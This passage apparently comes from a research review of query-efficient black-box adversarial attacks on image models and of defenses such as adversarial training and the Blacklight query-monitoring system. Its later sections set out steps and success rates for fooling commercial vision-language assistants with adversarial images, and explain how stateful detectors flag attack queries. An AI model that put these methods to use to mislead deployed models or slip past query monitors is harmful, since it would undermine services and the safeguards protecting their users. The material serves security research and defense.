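GFCS depends on the surrogate's gradient being a useful guide to the victim's. Yet Suya and colleagues had found the two almost perpendicular on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, as Liu and colleagues had on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues concluded that simply mixing the two gradients would not work, but left open whether a more sophisticated method could.

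The usual measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions, even a cosine close to 0 can be useful. If $d$ is the number of dimensions, the squared cosine between the victim's gradient and a random direction averages $1/d$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical cosine for a random direction is about 0.0026. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 is nearly perpendicular to the victim's gradient, but it is still about 19 times better aligned with it than a typical random direction.

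It is also possible to express this advantage in queries. Suppose the attacker measures the victim's slope along $q$ random directions, all perpendicular to one another, and combines the results in the best way. The squared cosine of the combined direction with the true gradient averages $q/d$. To match a surrogate gradient with cosine $\alpha$, the attacker therefore needs about

$$q = \alpha^{2} d$$

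random directions. For a cosine of 0.05 and 150,528 dimensions, that is 376 directions, each costing at least one query. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same cosine is worth only about eight.

A large perturbation budget also helps. Suppose an attacker who could see the victim's gradient would need a change of length 0.5 (a hypothetical figure) to fool the victim. If the loss changed at a constant rate, a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.05 would need a length of 10, which is within the 12.3 that GFCS allowed on images of this size. A typical random direction would need nearly 200.

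GFCS also depends less on the surrogate's quality than a simple mixture would. Adding a poor surrogate gradient to an estimate of the victim's gradient can make the estimate worse. In GFCS, the attacker tests each direction separately, tries both signs, and keeps a change only if it helps, so a bad direction wastes two queries but leaves the image unchanged.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculated how closely a surrogate's gradient must align with the true gradient to help a related attack. For a CIFAR-10-sized image and an estimate based on 200 directions, replacing one random direction with the surrogate's gradient improves the estimate once the cosine reaches about 0.014. This is roughly the average absolute cosine for a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, so the surrogate's gradient only has to align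 better than the random direction it replaces.

The measurements are therefore compatible with the success of GFCS. But Lord and colleagues did not report cosines, so how well the gradients were aligned in their tests is unknown. They argue that the low query counts show the networks to be very similar, but the arithmetic suggests that a modest resemblance might be enough to explain them.

### Searching the input of a trained generator

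TREMBA, which Huang and Zhang published in 2020, searches a smaller space. The attacker first trains a network in which an encoder compresses a photograph into a short code and a decoder expands the code into a full-sized perturbation that fools a surrogate. During the attack, the attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the code, using NES to estimate which adjustments bring the victim closer to the wrong label. A small adjustment to the code changes many pixels at once, in patterns that the decoder learned from fooling the surrogate.

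To search the smaller space, the attacker must first train a network. Lord and colleagues point out that a targeted attack requires a separate network for each target label. The training also requires a set of images that the attacker may not have.

More recent attacks of this kind try to make the generator adapt to new victims. MCGAttack, for example, trains the generator across several surrogates so that a few queries to the victim are enough to adjust it. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested MCGAttack in untargeted attacks with a limit of 100 queries per image. It succeeded on 82.6% of images against ResNet-50, with an average of 4.2 queries per success, and on 23.8% against Swin, a transformer, with an average of 30.8. These averages exclude the images on which the attack failed, so the ResNet-50 average is easier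 to compare with other results than the Swin average.

### Predicting the victim's scores

A gradient describes the surrogate only near one image, but the attacker can compute the surrogate's loss for any image without querying the victim. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses the surrogate's whole loss function as a first guess at the victim's.

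Bayesian optimization is a standard method for problems in which every measurement is expensive. It maintains a prediction of the unknown function, along with a measure of uncertainty at every point, and updates both after each measurement. The next point to measure is the one with the highest value of the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty. This favors images that look promising and images about which little is known. Ordinarily the prediction begins at zero everywhere. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, called P-BO, it begins as the surrogate's loss:

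$$\mu(x) = \lambda f'(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\left(\mathbf{y} - \lambda\mathbf{y}'\right)$$

Here $f'$ is the surrogate's loss, $\mathbf{y}$ lists the victim's losses on the images queried so far, and $\mathbf{y}'$ lists the surrogate's losses on the same images. The terms $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ depend on how close the images are to one another, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the surrogate. In this formula, a higher loss means the image is closer to fooling the victim.

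Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the attacker has queried a single image, for which the surrogate's loss was 2.0 and the victim's was 1.2, so the surrogate was too high by 0.8. The method uses this error to correct the surrogate's loss for other images, with larger corrections for more similar images. For an image with a similarity of 0.5 to the first and a surrogate loss of 3.0, it subtracts half of the error and predicts a victim loss of 2.6.

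On CIFAR-10, untargeted P-BO attacks with one surrogate succeeded on every image and averaged 14 to 19 queries on three victims, while Bayesian optimization without a surrogate averaged 81 to 93. P-BO's median was 11 queries. It uses the first ten on random images to start the search, so the first image chosen with the surrogate's help typically fooled the victim. For many of the attacked images, an ordinary transfer attack would probably also have worked, in a single query.

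ImageNet was harder, as it was for warm starts. Attacks averaged 95 queries on MobileNet-v2, 115 on Inception-v3 and 189 on the transformer ViT-B/16, with success rates of 98.7%, 91.4% and 83.6%. Without a surrogate, they averaged 133, 169 and 219 queries. Attacks also did worse when they relied fully on the surrogate, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. Success on Inception-v3 then fell to 60.8%, compared with 89.2% for Bayesian optimization without a surrogate.

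Cheng and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified case in which both losses are linear functions with gradients of length 1. Subtracting the surrogate's loss from the victim's leaves a simpler function to learn only if the cosine between the two gradients is at least 0.5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the gradients of two unrelated functions almost never have a cosine near 0.5. GFCS can use a far smaller cosine because the attacker tests each direction before relying on it.

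P-BO deals with this by choosing $\lambda$ again after every query to make the surrogate's predictions fit the victim's answers as closely as possible, so a poor surrogate does little harm but also contributes little. By the fifth round, $\lambda$ had settled at about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet.

### When the victim returns only a label

All of the methods above compare the victim's scores. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted label, and most small changes to the image don't cross the boundary between two categories where the label changes. *Ray search* instead measures how far the image has to move from the original photograph in a chosen direction before the label becomes wrong (or, in a targeted attack, becomes the target). The attacker looks for the direction with the shortest distance.

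Measuring one distance takes a binary search, in which the attacker repeatedly halves the interval between a distance that is too short and one that works. Finding a distance between 0 and 16 to within 0.01 takes about 11 queries, so estimating a gradient this way takes a great many. The Sign-OPT attack needs only one query per direction. The attacker tilts the current direction slightly and goes the same distance as before. If the attack still works there, the boundary is closer in the tilted direction, and if not, it is farther away. This gives the sign of the change in distance but not its size.

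Ma and colleagues add surrogates to this search. The attacker cannot directly compute the gradient of the distance on a surrogate, because that distance also comes from a binary search. But Ma and colleagues prove that, at the surrogate's own boundary, the gradient of its margin loss points in either the same direction as the gradient of the distance or the opposite one. The attacker can compute the margin loss gradient without querying the victim and include it among the directions to test.

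Testing only the sign gives every direction equal weight, so an accurate surrogate counts no more than a random direction. In the example with 3,072 dimensions and 200 directions, a surrogate gradient that matched the victim's perfectly would produce an estimate with a cosine of 0.07, lower than the 0.20 that random directions achieve alone. The main attack, Prior-OPT, therefore uses extra queries for a binary search along each surrogate's direction and weights the direction by the measured slope. It also combines the random directions into one and measures the slope along it.

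Ma and colleagues report the average size of the change to the image after a fixed number of queries, not the number of queries per success. Against Inception-v4, an untargeted attack counts as a success if the change is smaller than about 16.4. After 2,000 queries, the average size was 48.2 for Sign-OPT, 18.1 for Prior-OPT with one surrogate and 13.4 for Prior-OPT with two.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. Its method is called PARS-OPT when it uses surrogates and ARS-OPT when it doesn't. In untargeted attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, PARS-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 48.7% of images after 2,000 queries and 78.8% after 10,000, compared with 16.2% and 30.7% for ARS-OPT.

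In targeted attacks, the surrogates helped much less. The table shows the average size of the change against Inception-v4, where smaller is better.

| Attack | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 65.2 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Prior-OPT | Two | 42.6 | 21.4 | 18.0 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 43.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 |
| ARS-OPT-S | None | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |

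ARS-OPT-S samples its random directions on a coarser 56-by-56-pixel grid, which reduces the number of dimensions to 9,408. The surrogates give a clear advantage at 2,000 queries, but by 10,000 the attack without them is ahead. Against the transformer Swin, ARS-OPT-S was ahead of PARS-OPT even at 2,000 queries (34.8 versus 36.5).

One likely reason is that a direction leading to the target label on the victim may lead to a different label on the surrogate. Ma and colleagues then have to choose a substitute target for the surrogate, which makes the surrogate's gradient less relevant. Xu and colleagues also found that adding surrogates to ARS-OPT-S made the final result slightly worse. With enough queries, the attacker learns more from the victim than from any of these surrogates.

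### When to refine the image instead of the weights

The published query counts do not show which family is more efficient, because the experiments differ. BASES averages about three queries in targeted attacks with 20 surrogates, while GFCS has medians of 4 to 18 in untargeted attacks with one. The two studies also limit the size of the change differently. The requirements of each attack are a better basis for choosing between them.

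GFCS and P-BO are the obvious choices for an attacker with only one surrogate. GFCS also needs less computation, because each new direction takes one gradient from one surrogate, while weight search runs a multi-step attack on the whole ensemble before each query. Weight search looks stronger when the attacker has a large and varied ensemble, a specific target label and a budget of a few dozen queries. Its first image has already gone through a full attack on every surrogate, whereas GFCS starts from the original photograph and needed its slower fallback for most targeted images.

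If weight search fails, its best image is a natural starting point for a query attack, which can move in directions that the ensemble would never produce. Judging by the results of Suya and colleagues on ImageNet, this could still take thousands of queries per image, so it makes sense only if the query budget is large. Seed ordering is even easier to combine with weight search, because the attacker already submits an equal-weight image for every photograph and can use the victim's losses on the failures to decide which searches to continue.

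Training a generator is worthwhile only for an attacker who plans to alter many images, preferably toward the same label. Ray search suits a victim that returns only labels, because weight search needs losses to compare. But ray search needs thousands of queries, and in Xu and colleagues' targeted tests on Inception-v4 and Swin, an attack that used no surrogates got the best results at 15,000 and 20,000 queries.

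## The view that a few queries are enough

A rate limit can stop an attack only if the attack needs more queries than an ordinary user does. Someone sorting holiday photographs may send a service several hundred in an afternoon, and a limit that allows this also allows an attack that needs three queries. Cai and colleagues designed BASES with such limits in mind. They argue that attacks needing hundreds of queries are infeasible in many real applications because legitimate users cannot run many queries. They therefore capped BASES at 50 queries per image, whereas earlier tests of hybrid attacks had allowed 10,000 or more.

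On this view, keeping a model secret does little to stop an attacker, because public models can stand in for it. Lord and colleagues assume that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so an attack on one should carry over to another fairly easily. By "easy" they mean that a simple algorithm succeeds on nearly every image within a few queries. They take no position on whether real services give attackers the access the attack needs, but they say that anyone worried about such attackers should know how easy the attack is.

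### The ImageNet results

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs from a 2017 competition, which also supplied a target label for each. Cai and colleagues set the perturbation budget at 16, used 20 surrogates, and attacked three classifiers outside the ensemble. The table gives the targeted success rate and average number of queries for BASES and the two strongest rival methods, which could use up to 500 queries per image.

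| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 89.2%, 92 queries | 90.5%, 70 queries | 85.1%, 100 queries |
| GFCS | 89.1%, 101 queries | 95.2%, 76 queries | 92.9%, 86 queries |
| BASES | 95.9%, 3.0 queries | 99.4%, 1.8 queries | 99.7%, 1.8 queries |

BASES succeeded more often on every victim and needed, on average, at least 30 times fewer queries. The averages exclude images on which an attack failed, but this has little effect on the results for BASES. Counting every failure as 50 queries would raise its average on VGG-19 from 3.0 to about 4.9, and its averages on the other two victims would stay near 2.

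The comparison with GFCS is reasonably fair. Cai and colleagues gave GFCS the same 20 surrogates, adapted it to a cap on how much each pixel can change, and tried six step lengths to find the best one. TREMBA was at a disadvantage because they used its six published generators, which its developers had trained on only four surrogates, instead of training one for every target label. When BASES also had only four surrogates, it still succeeded more often at low query counts, but TREMBA could reach a higher success rate with more queries.

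A further test helps show where the advantage comes from. Cai and colleagues took the equal-weight images for DenseNet-121 and, whenever one failed, continued with Square Attack, a strong query attack that uses no surrogates. Square Attack succeeded on about a third of the 24.5% of images that had failed, and those successes took 238 queries on average. BASES starts from the same equal-weight images. Its overall success rate of 99.4% means it succeeded on about 98% of the images that had failed, and its overall average of 1.8 queries implies that those successes took a little over four queries on average.

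So once a transfer image has failed, trying other images made on the ensemble works far better than changing the pixels directly. This strongly supports searching in the space that the surrogates define. It doesn't show how much the victim's scores contribute, and the TransferBench comparison suggests they contribute little.

DenseNet-121 assigned the competition's target labels an average probability of about 9 in a million on the original photographs, so they were not easy targets, at least for that model. On 100 images, Cai and colleagues also targeted the label to which the victim assigned the lowest probability. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time, with an average of 2.2 queries, and no successful attack took more than 15. When the target was the victim's second most probable label, one query was nearly always enough.

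BASES had similar results on TinyImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 categories. With 16 surrogates, it made three victims produce the target label on all 1,000 images, using 1.5 to 2.0 queries on average. The Simulator attack, which trains one model to imitate many possible victims, averaged 1,959 to 2,558 queries and had a success rate of 84% to 90%.

Using so few queries requires more computation. On a graphics card from 2018, each query took about 18 seconds to prepare with 20 surrogates, so a typical attack took under a minute. That is little enough time to support the view, since the service can count an attacker's queries but not the computing time on private hardware that replaces them.

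From these tests, Cai and colleagues infer that targeted attacks can fool a wide range of models more than 90% of the time with as few as three queries. They add that the ensemble must be diverse enough to produce a working image for any given victim. They consider this a minor obstacle for ImageNet classifiers because so many are public, but concede that it could limit the attack on other tasks.

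### The Google Cloud Vision test

All of these victims were public classifiers trained on the same data as the surrogates. A commercial service is a harder test because its owner may have used different data, labels and kinds of model. Cai and colleagues tested the attack on Google Cloud Vision, using 100 photographs that it had labeled correctly and a lower perturbation budget of 12. With the same 20 surrogates, the untargeted attack succeeded on 91% of the images, using an average of 2.9 queries. TREMBA reportedly needed about eight in a similar experiment.

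The attack counted as a success if it changed the label at the top of the service's list to any other label. That rule would be reasonable on ImageNet, where the categories are meant to exclude one another and a new top label is normally wrong. But Google's labels cover objects, places, activities, species and products, so several can fit the same image. A photograph of a butterfly on a flower might correctly get "butterfly", "insect", "flower" and "pollinator". An attack that moves "insect" above "butterfly" succeeds by this rule even though every label on the list is still true.

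The 91% therefore includes an unknown number of harmless changes. A stricter test would count only images whose correct labels disappeared from the list or for which a chosen wrong label appeared at the top. It would also measure how often random noise of the same strength swaps the first two labels, which might happen when the service is nearly equally confident in both, and subtract that rate from the attack's.

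The 2016 Clarifai test by Liu and colleagues, which required a label close to the chosen target, succeeded only 18% of the time. Much of the gap between 18% and 91% probably comes from the different definitions of success, though the methods and services also differ too much for a precise comparison.

Even so, the test supports the view with evidence that the ImageNet results cannot provide. Within about three queries, images computed on public classifiers changed the output of a commercial system whose models, training data and full label set the attackers did not know. This does not establish that an attacker could gain anything from those changes.

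### Detecting objects and labeling pixels

Many systems have to do more than classify a photograph by its main subject. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and a segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel. If a few queries were enough only against classifiers, the view would have limited importance for applications such as driving.

In 2022 Cai and colleagues tried to make detectors miss stop signs. On 100 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16 and five surrogate detectors, their attack hid the sign from each of three victim detectors at least 99% of the time, using about two queries on average. Making a detector report a chosen wrong object is much harder, and a second problem appeared when they tried it.

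Detectors do not share a common loss. Different designs add up different penalties for the label, the position of the box and sometimes earlier stages of the calculation. In their 2023 study of detectors, Cai and colleagues found that in targeted attacks the loss of YOLOv3 was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN. If the two losses are 60 and 1 and have equal weights, reducing the first by 5% lowers the sum by 3, while reducing the second to zero lowers it by only 1. The attacker's optimization therefore works almost entirely on YOLOv3. The resulting images fooled YOLOv3 91.5% of the time and Faster R-CNN 27.9% of the time, even though the attacker had full access to both surrogates.

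An image that fools only one surrogate is little better than an ordinary single-model attack. Cai and colleagues therefore set the starting weights separately for each image:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_j}{N\,\mathcal{L}_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss of surrogate $i$ on the original photograph with the target output, and $N$ is the number of surrogates. Each loss multiplied by its weight equals the average loss, so every surrogate starts with the same influence on the sum. In the example, the weights are about 0.51 for YOLOv3 and 30.5 for Faster R-CNN, and both weighted losses are 30.5. These weights do not sum to 1, but PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so dividing both by their total would produce the same image. The calculation needs no queries to the victim.

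Cai and colleagues ran the attack with both balancing and weight search, with each alone and with neither, to separate their effects. They used 500 photographs from Pascal VOC, each containing two to six objects. In each photograph, the attack picked one object at random and tried to make the victim identify it as a kind of object that the victim had not detected in the original. The perturbation budget was 10, and the search could use up to five queries. The first two columns of results are for the surrogates and the last two are for victims.

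| Balancing | Search | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 27.9% | 91.5% | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| No | Yes | 61.4% | 99.4% | 24.3% | 15.4% |
| Yes | No | 71.1% | 85.7% | 30.9% | 12.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 86.0% | 96.9% | 53.2% | 29.0% |

Balancing alone did more than search alone on RetinaNet and three other victims, but not on DETR, which is based on a transformer. Search also helped more when combined with balancing. On RetinaNet, it added 22 percentage points with balancing and 13 without, presumably because five queries are too few for a search that changes one weight at a time to make up for a 60-fold difference.

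Searching with five queries instead of one nearly doubled the success rate on RetinaNet and more than doubled it on DETR. This seems to be the best evidence that the victim's feedback is useful, but the table cannot show how much of the gain depends on the victim's scores. If search worked only by shifting weight toward the more useful surrogate, the attack should become stronger on that surrogate and weaker on the other. Instead, it became stronger on both. Further optimization of the image would have that effect whatever the victim's answers were, and so would having several attempts instead of one.

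A few queries are not always enough. Most attacks on DETR failed. On COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of object, the supplement by Cai and colleagues gives the full method's success rates as 31.7% on RetinaNet and 15.4% on DETR. With a larger perturbation budget of 30, the rates on Pascal VOC rose to 78.9% for RetinaNet and 58.8% for DETR.

Reweighting an ensemble still takes far fewer queries than older query attacks on detectors. One older attack used 1,837 queries to reduce the accuracy score of a detector called ATSS from 0.54 to 0.04, and another used 3,500 to reduce it to 0.20. Cai and colleagues reduced it to zero with five surrogates and ten queries.

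For segmentation, the surrogates' losses are of similar size, so balancing them makes little difference. Cai and colleagues used photographs of city streets from Cityscapes, a perturbation budget of 8 and up to 20 queries. In the untargeted attack with six surrogates, the victims' average overlap with the correct regions fell from about 78% to between 4% and 5% before any search took place. The search reduced it further to between 1% and 2%. Limiting queries would not have helped, because the first image already made the output useless.

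Search mattered far more in the targeted attack, which tried to relabel the largest region in the picture, usually road or building, as the category a surrogate ranked least likely there. On two victims built on a larger network than the surrogates, the attack with four surrogates and no queries changed 26% and 17% of the region's pixels to the target category. With 20 queries, both figures rose to 64%. On two victims built on the same network as the surrogates, the share rose from about half to around 90%.

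Comparing a detector's output with a segmentation model's helps a defender catch such attacks mainly if the attacker doesn't expect it. Attacks made only on detectors rarely fooled the segmentation model, and attacks made only on segmentation models rarely fooled the detector. But when Cai and colleagues put two surrogates of each kind in one ensemble and searched over the weights, the resulting images were effective against both victims. At a perturbation budget of 10, the success rate on the detector and the share of relabeled pixels on the segmentation model were both between 60% and 70%, and at a budget of 20 both could exceed 80%.

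### Newer models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. Weight search is harder against them because the attacker gets neither a list of labels nor a score to compare. Surrogates can still guide queries to them. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues included large vision-language models in their tests of P-BO and reported fewer queries and higher success rates than earlier attacks.

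The closest recent counterpart to BASES is an attack called VISTA, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested on three commercial models. The aim is to make the model describe a photograph as if it showed the contents of a different, chosen picture. It works in this order:

1. The attacker covers parts of the photograph and asks the victim about each version, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with a hint that the target is present.
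2. From the changes in the replies, the attacker builds a map of the regions that most affect the victim's description.
3. Each of eight surrogates gets a weight. The weight is higher if the surrogate pays attention to the same regions as the map, and if it divides images into patches of about the same size as the covered areas.
4. The attacker computes the adversarial image on the weighted ensemble, concentrating the changes in the sensitive regions, and submits it.

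In BASES, the attacker learns how close each attempt came and adjusts the weights, while in VISTA the attacker makes all the queries before creating the attack image and then makes one attempt. VISTA uses 121 queries per image, far more than the three or so that BASES uses.

On 100 pairs of images, with a perturbation budget of 16, VISTA succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second version asked Qwen3-VL, a freely available model, the same questions and never queried the victim while making the image. It succeeded 93%, 81% and 64% of the time. With only 100 pairs, gaps of 4 to 6 points could be due to chance, so the 121 queries may have helped the attacker very little.

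Without the map, success on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hardest victim, fell from 70% to 19%. But an attacker can evidently get most of the map's information from another model's answers, without querying the victim. Removing the surrogate weighting lowered success by 13 or 14 points on each of the three models, a much larger effect than adaptive weights had in the untargeted classifier tests by Wang and colleagues. Part of the weighting depends only on patch size, though, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of the victim's answers.

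The definition of success is again generous. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful if an automatic similarity score between the descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture was at least 0.3. Human judges mostly agreed with these classifications. But when the researchers checked the GPT-5 descriptions for three keywords from the target picture, 91% contained at least one and only 22% contained all three.

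Attacks that use no feedback have also become strong against later models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, a transfer attack on an ensemble of surrogates, again with a budget of 16. Using the surrogates of a rival attack, MPCAttack, it succeeded at least 98% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 62% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 81% on GPT-6 Luna.

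These results support the claim that access limits give little protection, but for a somewhat different reason than BASES suggested. A service that allows only one query per image still has to accept the finished adversarial image. An attacker who fails on GPT-6.1 Sol could make another image with different surrogates or settings and try again. How much that would help depends on whether the attack fails on the same photographs each time, but a second or third attempt would be well within any ordinary limit.

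### Whether there is a defense

Lord and colleagues write in their ethics statement that there is "no straightforward 'defence'", because nobody understands well how to build useful networks without the properties that the attack exploits. If different networks are vulnerable because they learn similar things from similar data, then hiding one of them does not change what it has learned. The remark applies only if the victim reveals its scores and the attacker can find a suitable surrogate.

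Adversarial training changes what a network learns by training it on adversarial images with their correct labels. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested BASES against models trained this way, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, untargeted attacks, ten ordinary surrogates and a perturbation budget of only 4. BASES fooled a normally trained ResNet-50 81.1% of the time and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 2.8% of the time.

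A larger perturbation budget did not close the gap. At a budget of 16, as in the original BASES experiment, the rates were 99.6% and 13.8%. Doubling the number of queries raised the second rate only to 14.1%, so the attack was not failing simply for lack of queries. However the ordinary surrogates are weighted, they seem to produce hardly any images that work on such a victim.

Adversarial training is a defense, though perhaps not a straightforward one, since it often makes a model less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its effectiveness is also compatible with the view that a few queries are enough. Someone who believes that access limits protect very little can take it as a reason to work on the model itself instead of on its query rules.

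One comparison in the same study is harder to reconcile with the view. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with full access to the victim, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 43.8% of the time at the smaller budget, roughly 15 times as often as BASES did. Full access gives an attacker with good surrogates almost no advantage against an ordinary classifier, but the large gap Djilani and colleagues measured here means that keeping this model private did protect it, at least from an attacker whose surrogates had all been trained in the ordinary way.

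## The view that monitoring queries can stop these attacks

Adversarial training changes the model, but other defenses leave it unchanged and monitor what users send to it. In *stateful detection*, the service records past queries and flags any new one that closely resembles them. Someone sorting 300 holiday photographs sends 300 different pictures, while a query attacker sends slightly changed versions of the same picture. A rate limit treats these two users alike, but a service that compares the images can tell them apart.

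### Why a search leaves traces

To learn from the victim's answers, an attacker has to submit one version of an image, see the result and submit another. If both versions stay close to the original photograph, they are also close to each other. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Blacklight* that the attacker must submit at least two nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. In ImageNet attacks, they found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to make every query clearly different from all earlier ones, which is hard to do with a small perturbation budget.

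The argument also applies to hybrid attacks. Every image in a BASES attack differs from the original by at most 16 at each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, so any two of them differ by at most 32. The surrogates reduce the number of queries, but the second query still resembles the first. Only a pure transfer attack, which submits a single image, gives the service nothing to compare. This resemblance does not establish that an alarm would come soon enough to stop an attack that ends after two or three queries.

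### The first design

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first defense of this kind, for services that require an account. The service keeps a buffer of recent queries for each account and checks every new image against it:

1. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns the image into a list of 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar lists to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different lists to different images.
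2. The service finds the 50 closest lists in that account's buffer and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query, bans the account and clears its buffer.

With $E$ for the encoder and $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ for the closest stored queries, the average distance is

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert_2$$

The detector compares encodings of the images because a small rotation changes many pixel values, which would hide the resemblance if it used the simpler method of comparing pixels directly. With the encoder, the service also doesn't need to store its users' pictures. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone submitted them all in random order.

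They then ran two targeted attacks that need only hard labels, and both eventually succeeded on every image. NES used 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture of the target category and moves it toward the original photograph, used 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries, which is as often as the design allows, since it needs 50 stored queries for comparison. Even with the Boundary Attack, an attacker would therefore use up nearly 300 accounts on a single adversarial image, which is a serious burden if opening an account takes a credit card or a phone number.

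Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that trains a surrogate on the victim's labels for random variations of the photograph. It triggered only 82 detections, but it succeeded on 14% of images, and its targeted version failed. They took this as a sign that surrogates might make query attacks harder to detect.

### How Blacklight compares queries from every account

The first design depends on accounts being hard to get. In the published version of *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) object that attackers can easily get more. In their example, the earlier detector caught 6 of an attacker's 328 queries. The attacker changed accounts after each ban, and the answers to the other 322 queries were enough to complete the attack. Pooling all users' queries in one buffer would prevent this, but comparing each query with a million stored images took 12 seconds, while classifying the image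 took 0.05 seconds.

Stateful defenses have the same basic parts, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), and differ mainly in the features they extract from each image. Blacklight replaces the encoder with a fingerprint that is much quicker to look up:

1. **Quantize.** The service adds a secret random offset to each pixel value, wrapping around at 255, and sorts the results into six levels, most of them 50 wide. This removes many small changes. Without the offset, 103 and 110 would both fall into the same level.
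2. **Hash the segments.** The service arranges the pixel values in one long row and moves a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 50 values for ImageNet and 20 for CIFAR-10. A hash function converts each segment into a number that looks random. Identical segments always give the same number, but changing a single level gives an unrelated one.
3. **Keep a small fingerprint.** The service keeps only the 50 largest hashes. Two nearly identical images have most of their segments in common, so they also have most of their largest hashes in common.
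4. **Count the matches.** The service compares the fingerprint with every stored one, whichever account it came from. If more than 25 hashes match, it rejects the query.

The search is fast because an index records which earlier images contained each hash. With a million stored queries, checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds, and the database needed about 2 gigabytes.

The threshold of 25 separates similar and dissimilar images sharply. Suppose two images each have $N$ segments, of which $D$ differ, and the service keeps $S$ hashes and requires more than $T$ matches. In their 2020 draft, Li, Shan and colleagues prove that

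$$\Pr(\text{flag}) \le \sum_{k=T+1}^{S}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 segments. The bound is about 99.8% if 30% of them differ and about 0.1% if 70% differ. The measured detection rates were close to the bound.

### What Blacklight detected

In the 2020 draft, Blacklight detected all five attacks it was tested against, mostly after 2 to 6 queries. The published version covers eight attacks. The table shows four of them on ImageNet, all targeted and limited to 100,000 queries per image. Of these four, only NES used the victim's scores.

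| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without it | Queries before detection | Share of queries flagged | Success with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% | 0% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% | 0% |

Success fell to zero because the service refused to answer flagged queries. The attacker could keep submitting images, from any number of accounts, but learned almost nothing from them. The Boundary Attack took longest to detect because it shrinks the change to the image more slowly than the others do.

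These attacks need thousands of queries, so Li, Shan and colleagues also simulated much more efficient ones. They imagined an attacker who could work out the victim's exact gradient from each answer, ran white-box attacks on a CIFAR-10 model and counted each step as a query. Blacklight detected every attempt with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took 6.3 queries on average. It detected 81% of attempts with PGD, which took 3.1 queries on average, about the same as BASES.

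Blacklight also detected two of Suya and colleagues' hybrid attacks every time, after two queries on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those attacks needed 1,473 and 1,240 queries on average, and a detector of this kind cannot flag the first image in a sequence. In Suya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, nearly 64% of the starting images fooled the victim immediately. The 100% detection rate therefore means that either the surrogates in the Blacklight test were much worse than those in the CIFAR-10 tests, or the Blacklight test left out images that fooled the victim immediately.

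Blacklight raised few false alarms. Li, Shan and colleagues collected 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search terms and removed exact duplicates. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of the rest on average, even though the pictures in each set showed the same kind of object. A perceptual hash, the kind of fingerprint that services use to recognize edited copies of a picture, flagged more than 10%. Even at 0.37%, Facebook, which in their example processes about 300 million images a day, would get around 1.1 million false alarms daily. This is one reason they reject individual queries instead of banning accounts, since an honest user who is wrongly flagged then loses only one answer.

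### Judging the whole sequence

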